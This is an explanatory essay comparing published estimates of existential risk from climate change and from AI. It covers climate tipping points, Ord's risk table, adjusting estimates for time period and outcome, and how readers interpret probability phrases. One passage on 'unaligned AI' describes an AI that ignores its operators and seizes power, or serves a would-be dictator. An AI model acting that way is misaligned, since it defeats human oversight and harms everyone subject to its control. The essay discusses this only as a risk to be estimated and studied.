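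Tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself, can affect how much the world warms or how much damage the warming does. Thawing permafrost would release greenhouse gases, which at the upper end of model estimates could add about 1°C to a world already 6°C warmer. A collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat north would cool the North Atlantic region but probably weaken the Indian and West African monsoons. Halstead reports that the chance of this collapse at 4°C of warming is 1–5% in models, and thinks the true chance is probably higher. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to shrink irreversibly at about 2°C, which the world would slightly exceed even if countries met all their targets. They also warn that crossing one threshold can make it easier to cross another.

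### A chain with illustrative numbers

The table shows one route, in which the Earth warms by at least 6°C, civilisation collapses and humanity never recovers. The numbers are invented. Each one applies only if the events in the rows above have happened.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions rise far above the path that current policies imply | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The climate responds strongly enough to bring at least 6°C | 10% | 20% | 40% |
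| The damage causes a global collapse | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| All four | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 560 |

The high result is 360,000 times the low one. Emissions and climate sensitivity together account for a factor of 36, and the two social links account for a factor of 10,000. Better climate models would narrow the range a little, but most of it comes from uncertainty about famine, government and recovery, which climate models do not cover.

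Multiplying the middle values also gives too low an answer for someone who is unsure about them. A forecaster who thinks the three values in each row are equally likely, and the rows independent, should average each row before multiplying. The result is about 1 in 14,000, or 23 times the product of the middle values, because the high values pull the averages up. So a writer who multiplies best guesses will tend to report a lower risk than one who allows for being badly wrong, even if their best guesses are the same.

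The chain leaves out catastrophes at lower temperatures. In the middle column, the chance of reaching 6°C is 0.6%, whereas the chance of ending up between 2°C and 4°C might be 90%, 150 times as high. If warming in that range had even a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing collapse, it would contribute as much risk as warming of 6°C, assuming the chance of never recovering from a collapse is the same in both cases. A full estimate has to add up the risk across all levels of warming.

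Forecasts of warming, such as those collected in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, cover only the first two links. For later links, Metaculus has asked in stages whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, whether climate change or geoengineering will be the cause, and whether such a disaster would reduce the population by 95%. Multiplying the answers would not give a probability of extinction, because a 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people alive. The first question would also exclude a disaster that killed a billion people gradually over a century.

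### Heat, runaway warming and famine

Few researchers think warming by itself is likely to kill everyone. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the usual suggestions for how it could, and put the chance of warming directly causing extinction below 1 in a million.

Air that is too hot and humid for sweat to cool the body can kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. The IPCC projects that 50–75% of the world's population could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. But the danger may be limited to some days each year, when people can shelter in cooled buildings. According to 80,000 Hours, if the Earth warmed by 12°C, most of the land where people now live would be too hot to survive on for at least a few days a year. At 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are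 now temperate. People could still live in cooler places. Melting all the polar ice would raise the sea by about 80 metres, which would flood fifty major cities but leave most land dry.

A runaway greenhouse effect could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water, and on Venus this process may have boiled away an ocean. In the milder version, a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and slowly escapes into space. Ord regards these as the only known ways climate change could directly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. Halstead reports that, in models, a runaway effect requires at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, about seven times the present level.

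There does not seem to be enough fossil fuel for that. Estimates of how much people could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and each ppm of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere contains about 2.1 billion tonnes. Even if people burned all 3 trillion tonnes and none of the carbon went into the oceans or forests, the concentration would reach only about 1,800 ppm. The Earth has also been as much as 17°C hotter than now without losing its oceans. This is the best-supported step in the argument for a low direct risk, because it depends on quantities that geologists can estimate.

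The loss of low clouds is a more plausible danger. In one model, the low clouds that shade large parts of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200–1,300 ppm, adding 8°C to the roughly 5°C of warming that the carbon dioxide would already have caused. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists this among the extreme possibilities that scientists have not ruled out, and the modellers acknowledge large uncertainties. Kemp and colleagues say that concentrations could approach the threshold by the end of the century. Emissions would have to grow enormously for that to happen, because at today's rate of about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with about half staying in the air, it would take around 300 years. One expert told 80,000 Hours that 13°C of warming would probably kill hundreds of millions of people through drought and failed harvests, a horrific disaster but far from extinction.

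The two sides' claims about food can both be true, though they sound contradictory. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the leading maize-growing regions in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C. Halstead concludes from the research on climate impacts that the average person will eat more than today even at 4°C, because farming keeps improving. The maize study is about bad harvests of one crop, while Halstead's conclusion is about an average over many crops, years and people, which can rise while people in some countries starve. Neither shows how food shortages could cause human extinction. Temperatures would have to rise by more than 10°C to destroy agriculture in India, and even then farmers could grow food in places that are now too cold.

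Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get the probability of extinction above 1 in 100,000. His figure covers all future time, Ord's covers one century, and Pamlin and Armstrong's climate entry covers two. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 includes other outcomes besides extinction, and he also makes more allowance for ignorance. He argues that the combined uncertainty about emissions, climate sensitivity and feedbacks means we can say very little about the upper limit of warming, and that such large changes to the Earth might ruin humanity in some way nobody has identified.

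80,000 Hours answers that the IPCC has already considered unknown effects and found them about as likely to reduce warming as to increase it. According to one reader who checked the passage, the IPCC made a narrower claim, that its combined estimate of climate sensitivity needed no extra allowance for unknowns because the separate lines of evidence were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. That supports the second link in the chain but doesn't address how societies respond to extreme heat. Ord's allowance for the unknown is therefore reasonable, but its size is a guess, and an allowance a tenth or a hundredth as large would be hard to refute.

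The low estimates are also less independent than they look. MacAskill relied on Halstead's research when he concluded that the direct risk is very low, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for his comments.

### War, pandemics and a harder recovery

Climate change could also raise the risk of another disaster. To estimate this indirect risk, a forecaster multiplies the extra probability of that disaster by the chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. If warming raises the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century by one percentage point, and such a war has a 1% chance of being an existential catastrophe, the indirect risk is 1 in 10,000. If warming adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the risk is 1 in 100,000.

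There are two published estimates of climate change's indirect contribution to existential risk. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 1 in 10,000, although another version of its article says 1 in 1,000. Halstead's best guess is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. The tenfold gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 could come from a difference of less than one percentage point in the chance of war, and nobody can measure the effect of warming on war that precisely.

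Halstead reasons that failed harvests might cause a civil war in a poor country, and that countries in civil war are more likely to enter disputes with their neighbours. But researchers agree that poverty and weak government have so far done much more than climate to cause civil wars, and few have studied climate's effect on wars between states. He finds it hard to see how warming could be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. He thinks warming could more plausibly contribute to war between India and Pakistan, perhaps over scarce water in Kashmir, though he expects other causes to matter more there too.

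Kemp and colleagues think this approach misses how disasters combine. Warming could help diseases spread to new regions or pass from animals to people. It could also strain food supplies, finance and government in many countries at once, with each failure worsening the others, as happened among banks in 2007 and 2008. They mapped the places where extreme heat would coincide with fragile governments, nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map identifies places worth studying but cannot show how often heat would lead a fragile state to use a nuclear weapon or lose control of a pathogen.

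Attempts to limit warming could also be dangerous. Governments might cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly. Estimates of existential risk depend mostly on the worst outcomes, and Kemp and colleagues note that spraying could make the worst outcome worse even while making the typical outcome better than the warming it offsets.

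Climate change could also make it harder to recover from a catastrophe it did not cause. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to grow food in a less hospitable climate, and they would have less fuel for rebuilding industry if earlier generations had burned the accessible coal and oil. Someone compiling risk estimates could count this added risk under nuclear war or under climate change.

Halstead proposes a rule that risks with larger direct effects also have larger indirect effects, which would put climate change well below AI and engineered pandemics in both. The rule is doubtful for climate change, which acts slowly and affects every country for centuries. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks climate change below those risks, thinks the indirect risk from climate change may be a hundred times the direct risk.

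### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues give no probability of extinction. They argue that damage from climate change involves deep uncertainty, in which people know neither the probabilities of the outcomes nor their full range. They also think the usual definition of existential risk is too ambiguous for scientific work, because it depends on what people value in the long term. They refer instead to extinction and to a global catastrophe that kills 25% of humanity. They call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme", and current policies lead to nearly that much warming.

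"Climate Endgame: Exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios" (Kemp et al., 2022) argues that researchers neglect the worst cases. It cites a text analysis of IPCC reports, which found that they discuss warming of 3°C or more less than its likelihood warrants. The paper attributes the neglect to the focus on the Paris targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist, and the difficulty of modelling disasters that spread from one system to another. It calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, since none has been published. If researchers do neglect the worst cases, the absence of extinction from the IPCC's reports is weak evidence of safety, because the IPCC summarises existing research.

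They also point out that climate change played a part in all five mass extinctions, and that people are now adding carbon to the air at a geologically unprecedented speed. Halstead replies that hot periods and rapid warming have not brought ecological disaster in the past 145 million years. The record he cites is more reassuring about high temperatures than about such a fast rise.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agree that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but deny that researchers neglect them. They found that the highest-emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Pielke adds in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* that apocalyptic language is already common in the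 UN Secretary-General's speeches.

Burgess and colleagues also object to a scenario that "Climate Endgame" relies on, in which the world has no climate policy and still depends heavily on coal in 2100. Under that scenario and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. The criticism is fair, but it affects the timing of the warming more than the amount. The scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, and UNEP now expects warming under current policies to reach that level in about 2100 and keep rising afterwards.

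For a more plausible path, with 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, Burgess and colleagues cite damage of about 2–15% of the world's economic output. They expect output per person to more than double in most countries even in a pessimistic scenario. If it only doubled and climate change then reduced it by 15%, it would still be 70% higher than today. This is good evidence about the likely outcome but much weaker evidence about collapse, because economic models of this kind usually leave out wars and the worst tipping points, as Halstead acknowledges.

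They add that exaggerated fears have done harm. Inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. This harm is a reason to be careful with public claims about climate change, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

In their reply, Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that counting how often studies mention high-emissions scenarios does not measure how much research has been done on catastrophe. Researchers can assume very high emissions but estimate only the average crop loss, not whether governments would survive it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues also object to the custom of ending projections in 2100, because it leaves out later warming. They have the better argument on both points, but they have not shown that the neglected outcomes are likely.

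Other published letters were more sympathetic. In one, Ruhl and Craig doubted that the IPCC was the right body to assess extreme risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to limit its conclusions to what everyone can accept, but they thought few other bodies could match its legitimacy and experience.

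## Putting AI and climate change on the same footing

The claim that AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe rests on two of Toby Ord's estimates in a table in *The Precipice*. The table gives his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
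| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
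| All man-made risks | 1 in 6 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, resource depletion and biodiversity loss. "Other man-made risks" include nanotechnology, dystopian societies and microbes brought back from other planets. If the risks were independent, their combined probability would be about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk, and removing climate change would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

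Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise. He meant each one to have the right order of magnitude, and thought it could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts the risk from AI between 3.3% and 30% and the risk from climate change between 0.033% and 0.3%, so the AI risk could be anywhere from 11 to 900 times the climate risk.

Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a factor of 3 surprisingly narrow for this subject. One reader suggested that it only reflects rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of up to about 3.2, the square root of ten, so Ord may only have meant that he had the right power of ten. Aird doubted that anyone could be sure even of that. He also noted that the risk from AI cannot be a hundred times higher than 1 in 10 but could be hundreds of times lower,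 whereas an estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be far too low or far too high.

In February 2024 Ord reviewed the four best-known entries in a talk but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from AI and pandemics had changed in many ways with no clear overall direction. None of the four risks had changed much relative to the rounding in his estimates.

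He lowered his estimate of the climate risk because emissions were heading well below the worst standard scenario and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. When he wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C. By 2024 the IPCC considered it 95% likely to be below 5°C. He pointed out that people had reduced the danger from emissions, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

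On nuclear war, he cited the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. On AI, he disliked the race between large companies but welcomed governments' new interest in the risk. He was somewhat reassured that language models learn about human values from what people write and are not inherently agents. Developers have since turned many of them into agents, as he expected, which weakens that reassurance. His 2024 view implies that the ratio of AI risk to climate change risk should be somewhat above 100, and that nuclear war should no longer be rated equal to climate change.

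### What "unaligned AI" covers

An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that acts on the goals or values people want it to have. Aird could not find an exact definition in Ord's book and counted five kinds of catastrophe that Ord's entry might include. An AI might ignore its operators' wishes and seize power. It might try to follow those wishes but make a catastrophic mistake. It might obey a would-be dictator. It might serve the values people think they hold, and so create a future they would have rejected after more thought. Or a system with no aims of its own might do damage as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategies.

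Ord focuses on an AI that seizes control, which he considers the most plausible of these dangers. He also mentions a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI is higher. Aird tentatively thinks the first four kinds all contribute substantially. If they were equally likely and independent, and Ord's figure covered only one of them, their combined risk would be 34%.

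A dictatorship kept in power by AI could also belong under dystopian societies, which Ord counts among the other man-made risks. Readers can't work out a figure for AI in general from the table, because Ord didn't divide that entry into its parts.

### The same outcome over the same period

Most people who compare AI with climate change take their two risk estimates from different sources. Before dividing one by the other, they should check, in order, that the estimates describe the same outcome, cover the same period, are based on the same assumptions about future policy, treat indirect effects in the same way, do not double-count any catastrophe and, if possible, come from the same estimator.

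Even estimates from the same publication can refer to different outcomes. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance that extreme climate change does enough damage to threaten a collapse at 5%, and the chance that it permanently ruins civilisation or kills everyone at 0.01%. For AI, they gave 0–10% for both outcomes, and thought an extremely intelligent AI more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. Comparing the 5% for climate change with the 10% for AI suggests that AI is at most twice as dangerous. But for the permanent outcome, the AI estimate ranges from zero to 1,000 times the climate change estimate.

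Even the figure of 1,000 is unfair to AI, because the climate estimate covers 200 years and the AI estimate covers 100. To convert between periods, suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance p in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The climate figure of 0.01% over 200 years corresponds to a yearly chance of 5 in 10 million. Over a century, that gives 1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^100, or about 0.005%. The top of the AI range is 2,000 times as high. Comparing the yearly climate figure with the AI figure for a century would wrongly give a ratio of 200,000.

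Multiplying the yearly chance by 100 would also have given 0.005%, but this shortcut works only for small chances. In Pamlin and Armstrong's example, an event with a 1% chance each year has a 63.4% chance of happening within a century, while multiplication would give 100%.

The result is lower still if the 1% is an average of several possibilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The chance over a century is 0% in the first case and 86.7% in the second, which averages to 43.4%. The average yearly chance is still 1%, but putting that 1% into the formula would overstate the risk over the century by 20 percentage points.

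It makes sense to assume a constant yearly risk for asteroids, but not for warming, which accumulates, and usually even less so for AI. The danger from AI systems far more capable than today's may be greatest in the first few years, before anyone knows how to control them, and then fall if people learn how.

If a forecaster in 2026 gives AI a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2050, a constant rate would imply a 19% chance over a hundred years. But if she expects the dangerous period to be over by 2050, her figure for the century should be barely above 5%. Assuming a constant rate can also make an estimate too low. Spreading Ord's 10% evenly over a century leaves only 2.6% for the first 25 years, which is much too low for someone who shares his total but expects very capable AI soon.

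She can instead estimate when such systems will arrive. If she gives them a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and thinks their arrival has a 10% chance of quickly leading to catastrophe, her estimate of the risk is 6% by 2050 and 9% by 2100.

Small differences between forecast periods rarely matter. Some forecasts made in 2022 run to 2100, while Ord's run for a hundred years. At a constant rate, a 0.38% chance over 78 years becomes only 0.49% over 100 years.

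### Policy, indirect effects and double counting

Forecasts of AI risk usually allow for how people will respond to the danger, while climate estimates often assume particular policies. Ord notes that many of the direst climate predictions assume the highest standard emissions scenario. In the middle column of the illustrative chain for 6°C of warming, emissions had only a 3% chance of rising far above the path that current policies imply. Taking such high emissions for granted makes the climate risk look 33 times higher. If that figure were compared with an AI estimate that already allows for regulation, the ratio of AI risk to climate risk would appear to be 3 when it should be 100.

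The AI and climate estimates should also include the same kinds of indirect effect. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk from warming below 1 in a million and the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000. A 1% estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe might include pandemics that AI helped people design. That estimate is more than 10,000 times the direct climate risk, but about 100 times the climate risk if the latter also includes wars that failed harvests helped start.

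When estimates include indirect effects, they can easily count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose half of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics would require help from AI. Moving that half to AI raises the AI entry from 10% to 11.7% and lowers the pandemic entry from 3.3% to 1.7%. Someone who raises the AI entry but forgets to lower the pandemic entry will get a total of 15% instead of 13.3%.

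Environmental risks overlap in the same way. Aird was surprised that Ord rated other environmental damage as great a risk as climate change, and suspected the figure was too high. If warming drives species extinct and their loss ruins harvests, the disaster could fall under either heading. Someone comparing AI with environmental damage as a whole could add the two entries to get about 1 in 500, which halves the ratio to 50, but should first make sure the entries don't overlap.

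### The same estimator

People differ in how readily they assign high probabilities to disasters. If a pessimistic forecaster triples every estimate, the ratio between any two of them stays the same. But if the estimates come from different people, the ratio can combine one person's pessimism with another's optimism. Dividing the 3% for AI from the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by John Halstead's best guess of 0.001% for climate change gives a ratio of 3,000. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by Ord's 0.1% for climate change gives 3.8, and neither ratio is based on one source's estimates of both risks.

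Having one person estimate both risks does not put them on the same footing if that person's errors are much larger for one than for the other. One blogger simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two halves were equally dangerous, but the researcher's typical error was a factor of 10 for the well-studied threats and a factor of 100 for the speculative ones. In the median case, the top-ranked speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top-ranked well-studied one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. The threats at the top of a ranking tend to be those the researcher has overestimated, and larger errors push speculative threats further up.

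The blogger compares this with the hundredfold gap Ord sees between the risks from AI and nuclear war. But the size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can check, such as how rare truly dangerous threats are. The simulated researcher also chooses the top threat by its number alone, whereas people worry about AI because of particular arguments, which may be good or bad. The simulation gives a reason to lower a ratio when the larger of the two numbers is also the less certain, but it cannot show that Ord's ratio is an illusion.

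### The ratio as a range

A fairer comparison starts with a range for each risk. The range for AI can run from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, and an illustrative range for climate change might run from Halstead's 0.001% to Ord's 0.1%. The table divides each AI figure by each climate figure.

| | Climate change at 0.001% | Climate change at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI at 0.38% | 380 | 3.8 |
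| AI at 3% | 3,000 | 30 |

The ratio therefore runs from 3.8 (the lowest AI figure divided by the highest climate figure) to 3,000 (the highest AI figure divided by the lowest climate figure). People sometimes divide low by low and high by high, which here would give 30 to 380. That narrower range is right only if the same mistake would push both estimates up or down together, as a forecaster's general pessimism might.

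If the errors are unrelated, the two extreme combinations are less likely than either extreme alone. If each range also covers the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% for the ratio is about 9 to 1,300.

Ord's single figure of 100 lies close to the middle of these ranges, but it looks much more exact than it is. Uncertainty about climate change widens the range of the ratio by a factor of 100, while uncertainty about AI widens it by a factor of only about eight, so better climate estimates would narrow it more. The AI range is narrower partly because it uses the medians of two groups, and individual estimates vary more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while the sceptics in the later collaboration gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe. If the risk from AI were 0.12%, it would be only slightly greater than a climate risk of 0.1%.

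Someone who needs a single ratio should average each risk's probabilities before dividing, so that the ratio compares the forecaster's actual probabilities for the two risks. If the two values for each risk are equally likely, the average is 1.69% for AI and 0.0505% for climate change, which makes AI about 33 times as likely to cause the catastrophe. Averaging the four ratios in the table instead would not make that comparison, and it would give about 850, mostly because one of the ratios is 3,000.

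The example also fails the outcome check because its AI figures are for extinction, while its climate figures include unrecoverable collapse. Adding permanent disempowerment and other outcomes to the AI figures would raise the ratio, as would restricting the climate figures to extinction. The range of 3.8 to 3,000 is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

### Shares of the total

Another way to compare estimators who disagree about the total risk is to look at how each divides it among different catastrophes. An analysis on an online forum does this with predictions from Metaculus. For each kind of catastrophe this century, the analyst took the forecasters' probabilities that it would kill at least 10% or at least 95% of humanity. He combined these with his own and another researcher's guesses about how likely the survivors would be to die out.

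For AI, the forecasts implied a 7.2% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people, and the analyst's guesses implied about a 39% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Smaller catastrophes added a little, bringing the total chance of extinction to 2.84%. For climate change, including attempts to engineer the climate, the total was 0.0106%. The table compares the resulting shares with those he worked out from Ord's book.

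| | Share in the Metaculus analysis | Share in Ord's table |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 66.6% | 60% |
| Climate change | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Engineered biology | 5.2% | 20% |

Total risk is 4.3% in the Metaculus analysis and 1 in 6 in Ord's table, but AI makes up a similar share of it in both, and climate change makes up less than 1%. AI is 268 times as dangerous as climate change in the Metaculus analysis and 100 times as dangerous in Ord's table. The two also measure different outcomes, since the Metaculus analysis covers only extinction. In the forecasts it draws on, the figures for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity are 9.6% for AI and 1.6% for climate change, a ratio of only 6.

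Each risk's share also depends on which total the analyst divides by. He used Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6, but the separate entries in Ord's table add up to 19%, and dividing by that would reduce AI's share to 53%.

The agreement about AI is weaker evidence if the forecasters had already seen Ord's numbers. *The Precipice* came out in 2020, and people who forecast human extinction in their spare time are among the people most likely to have read it. Aird admitted that just learning Ord's estimates changed his own considerably. He also noted that later estimates might resemble Ord's because Ord was about right or because other forecasters had anchored on his numbers.

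If two equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of 2/(1 + r) independent estimates. When the errors are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the two count as two independent estimates. When r is 0.8, they count as about 1.1, so the second estimate adds hardly anything.

The Metaculus analysis gives nuclear war a share almost twelve times as large as Ord's, and engineered biology a share only about a quarter of his. The forecasters evidently didn't copy his whole table, although they could still have absorbed the general idea that AI is the largest risk. The differences may also come from the analyst's guesses about survivors. Estimates from people who wrote down their numbers before seeing anyone else's would be better evidence, and Aird published a blank version of his spreadsheet for that purpose.

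### Climate change as a risk factor

A forecaster who counts climate change as a risk factor estimates its contribution as the amount by which the total risk would fall if the climate stopped changing.

Counting the catastrophes that warming helps cause is unlikely to displace AI from the top of Ord's ranking. His estimates for nuclear war, both kinds of pandemic and other environmental damage add up to about 3.5%. Even if all of that risk depended on warming, the figure for climate change would rise only to about 3.6%, compared with 10% for AI. Climate change could overtake AI only if it also caused a large part of the risk from AI itself or from Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" categories. The order lower down the list changes easily. If warming were responsible for just a tenth of the 3.5%, climate change would come to about 0.45%, more than four times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

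AI's lead is less secure at the bottom of the range. With AI at 0.38% and climate change at 0.1%, the indirect effects of climate change would need to add more than 0.28 percentage points to reverse the order. If a full-scale nuclear war had a 1% chance of being an existential catastrophe, warming would have to raise the chance of such a war by 28 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If that 1% were 10% instead, an increase of 2.8 points would be enough. Halstead would probably still consider that too high, but it isn't absurd. The ranking here depends heavily on whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war.

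AI may also make war more likely, so a fair comparison has to count it as a risk factor too. If AI and climate change each add 0.28% this way, the totals are 0.66% for AI and 0.38% for climate change. AI is still the larger risk, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.8. Adding the same amount to two risks never changes their order, but it brings their ratio closer to 1.

Figures of this kind measure how much safer humanity would be without a given danger, and they can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a war would break out only if harvests failed and an AI system also gave a government bad advice. Preventing either would prevent the war, so its full probability belongs in both figures. Someone ranking AI and climate change by how much removing each would reduce the risk can count the war for both, but someone dividing the total risk into shares must count it only once.

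## Stating the comparison to others

A writer can compare AI and climate change on equal terms and still mislead readers, who may not take a probability the way the writer meant it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views on AI techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Her remark bewildered experts, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%.

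### Words or numbers

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, but readers understand the same words very differently. The IPCC tries to solve this problem by giving its authors seven phrases with fixed meanings.

| Phrase | Meaning in IPCC reports |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
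| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people interpret the IPCC's probability phrases. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC meant by the phrase in each. One group saw only the sentences. Another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

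Without numbers in the sentences, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the same as "unlikely". Being able to look up the definitions hardly helped. Only 7.5% of readers who could do so gave a range entirely below 10% for "very unlikely", compared with 4.6% of those who could not. Putting the range in the sentence lowered the median to 17%, which was still too high. A quarter of readers thought the authors might mean less than 70% by "very likely".

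Some of the sentences contained a double negative, such as a claim that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. This might have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. In a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, people in every sample also took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016) summarised this study for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, and advised it to print a numerical range beside every phrase and to bring its definitions closer to ordinary usage.

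Readers who make this mistake will greatly overestimate a small existential risk. If a writer calls a 3% chance of extinction "very unlikely", many people will imagine a probability several times higher. The IPCC's vocabulary also has no phrases to distinguish between very small probabilities. Ord's 0.1% for climate change, Halstead's 0.001% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI are all "exceptionally unlikely", even though the largest is 380 times the smallest. Anyone comparing AI with climate change therefore has to use numbers.

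Phrases that express the same probability can also direct attention to different things. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared phrases such as "unlikely" and "a small probability". In the first experiment, people took these two phrases to mean 19% and 15% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But when asked to complete a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability". In an earlier study that the paper cites, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability" of happening.

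The choice of phrase also affected how much agreement people assumed among scientists. In one experiment, 802 people read a projection about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". People were about equally concerned with all three wordings, although in a later experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

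Juanchich and colleagues recommend "a small probability" so that readers don't overestimate how much climate scientists disagree. With estimates of existential risk, readers may underestimate disagreement instead. Specialists disagree about AI, but readers who see only "3%" may assume a consensus. The writer can prevent this by saying whose estimate it is.

### Ranges, formats and names

Writing "Ord estimated" makes it clear that the number is one person's judgement, whereas "the risk is" makes it sound like a measurement. "Experts say" is hardly better if only one expert said it. The writer should also give the date of the estimate.

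A range shows more of the uncertainty than a single figure, but it can make the writer look less competent. A wide interval is more likely to contain the truth, yet people perceive it as less certain (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019, *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*). This tempts writers to narrow the range. Readers notice the width, however. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower numerical ranges thought "very unlikely" spanned 12 percentage points, compared with 20 for those who saw wider ones. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise writers to match the width to the quality of the evidence.

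The writer should also explain what a range represents. "Between 0.38% and 3%" could mean that one forecaster is unsure, or that two groups gave different medians. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two figures were group medians, and many participants gave figures outside that range. A reader who mistakes the range for a confidence interval will overestimate how much forecasters know.

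It is easy to miss a zero in a very small percentage such as 0.001%. Writing "1 in 100,000" avoids that problem, but it can be confusing in comparisons because the smaller risk has the larger number. A writer comparing two risks can give both the same denominator. Ord's estimates then become 100 in 1,000 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and readers can see the difference without doing arithmetic. The same method works for smaller risks, such as "10 in a million" and "1 in a million".

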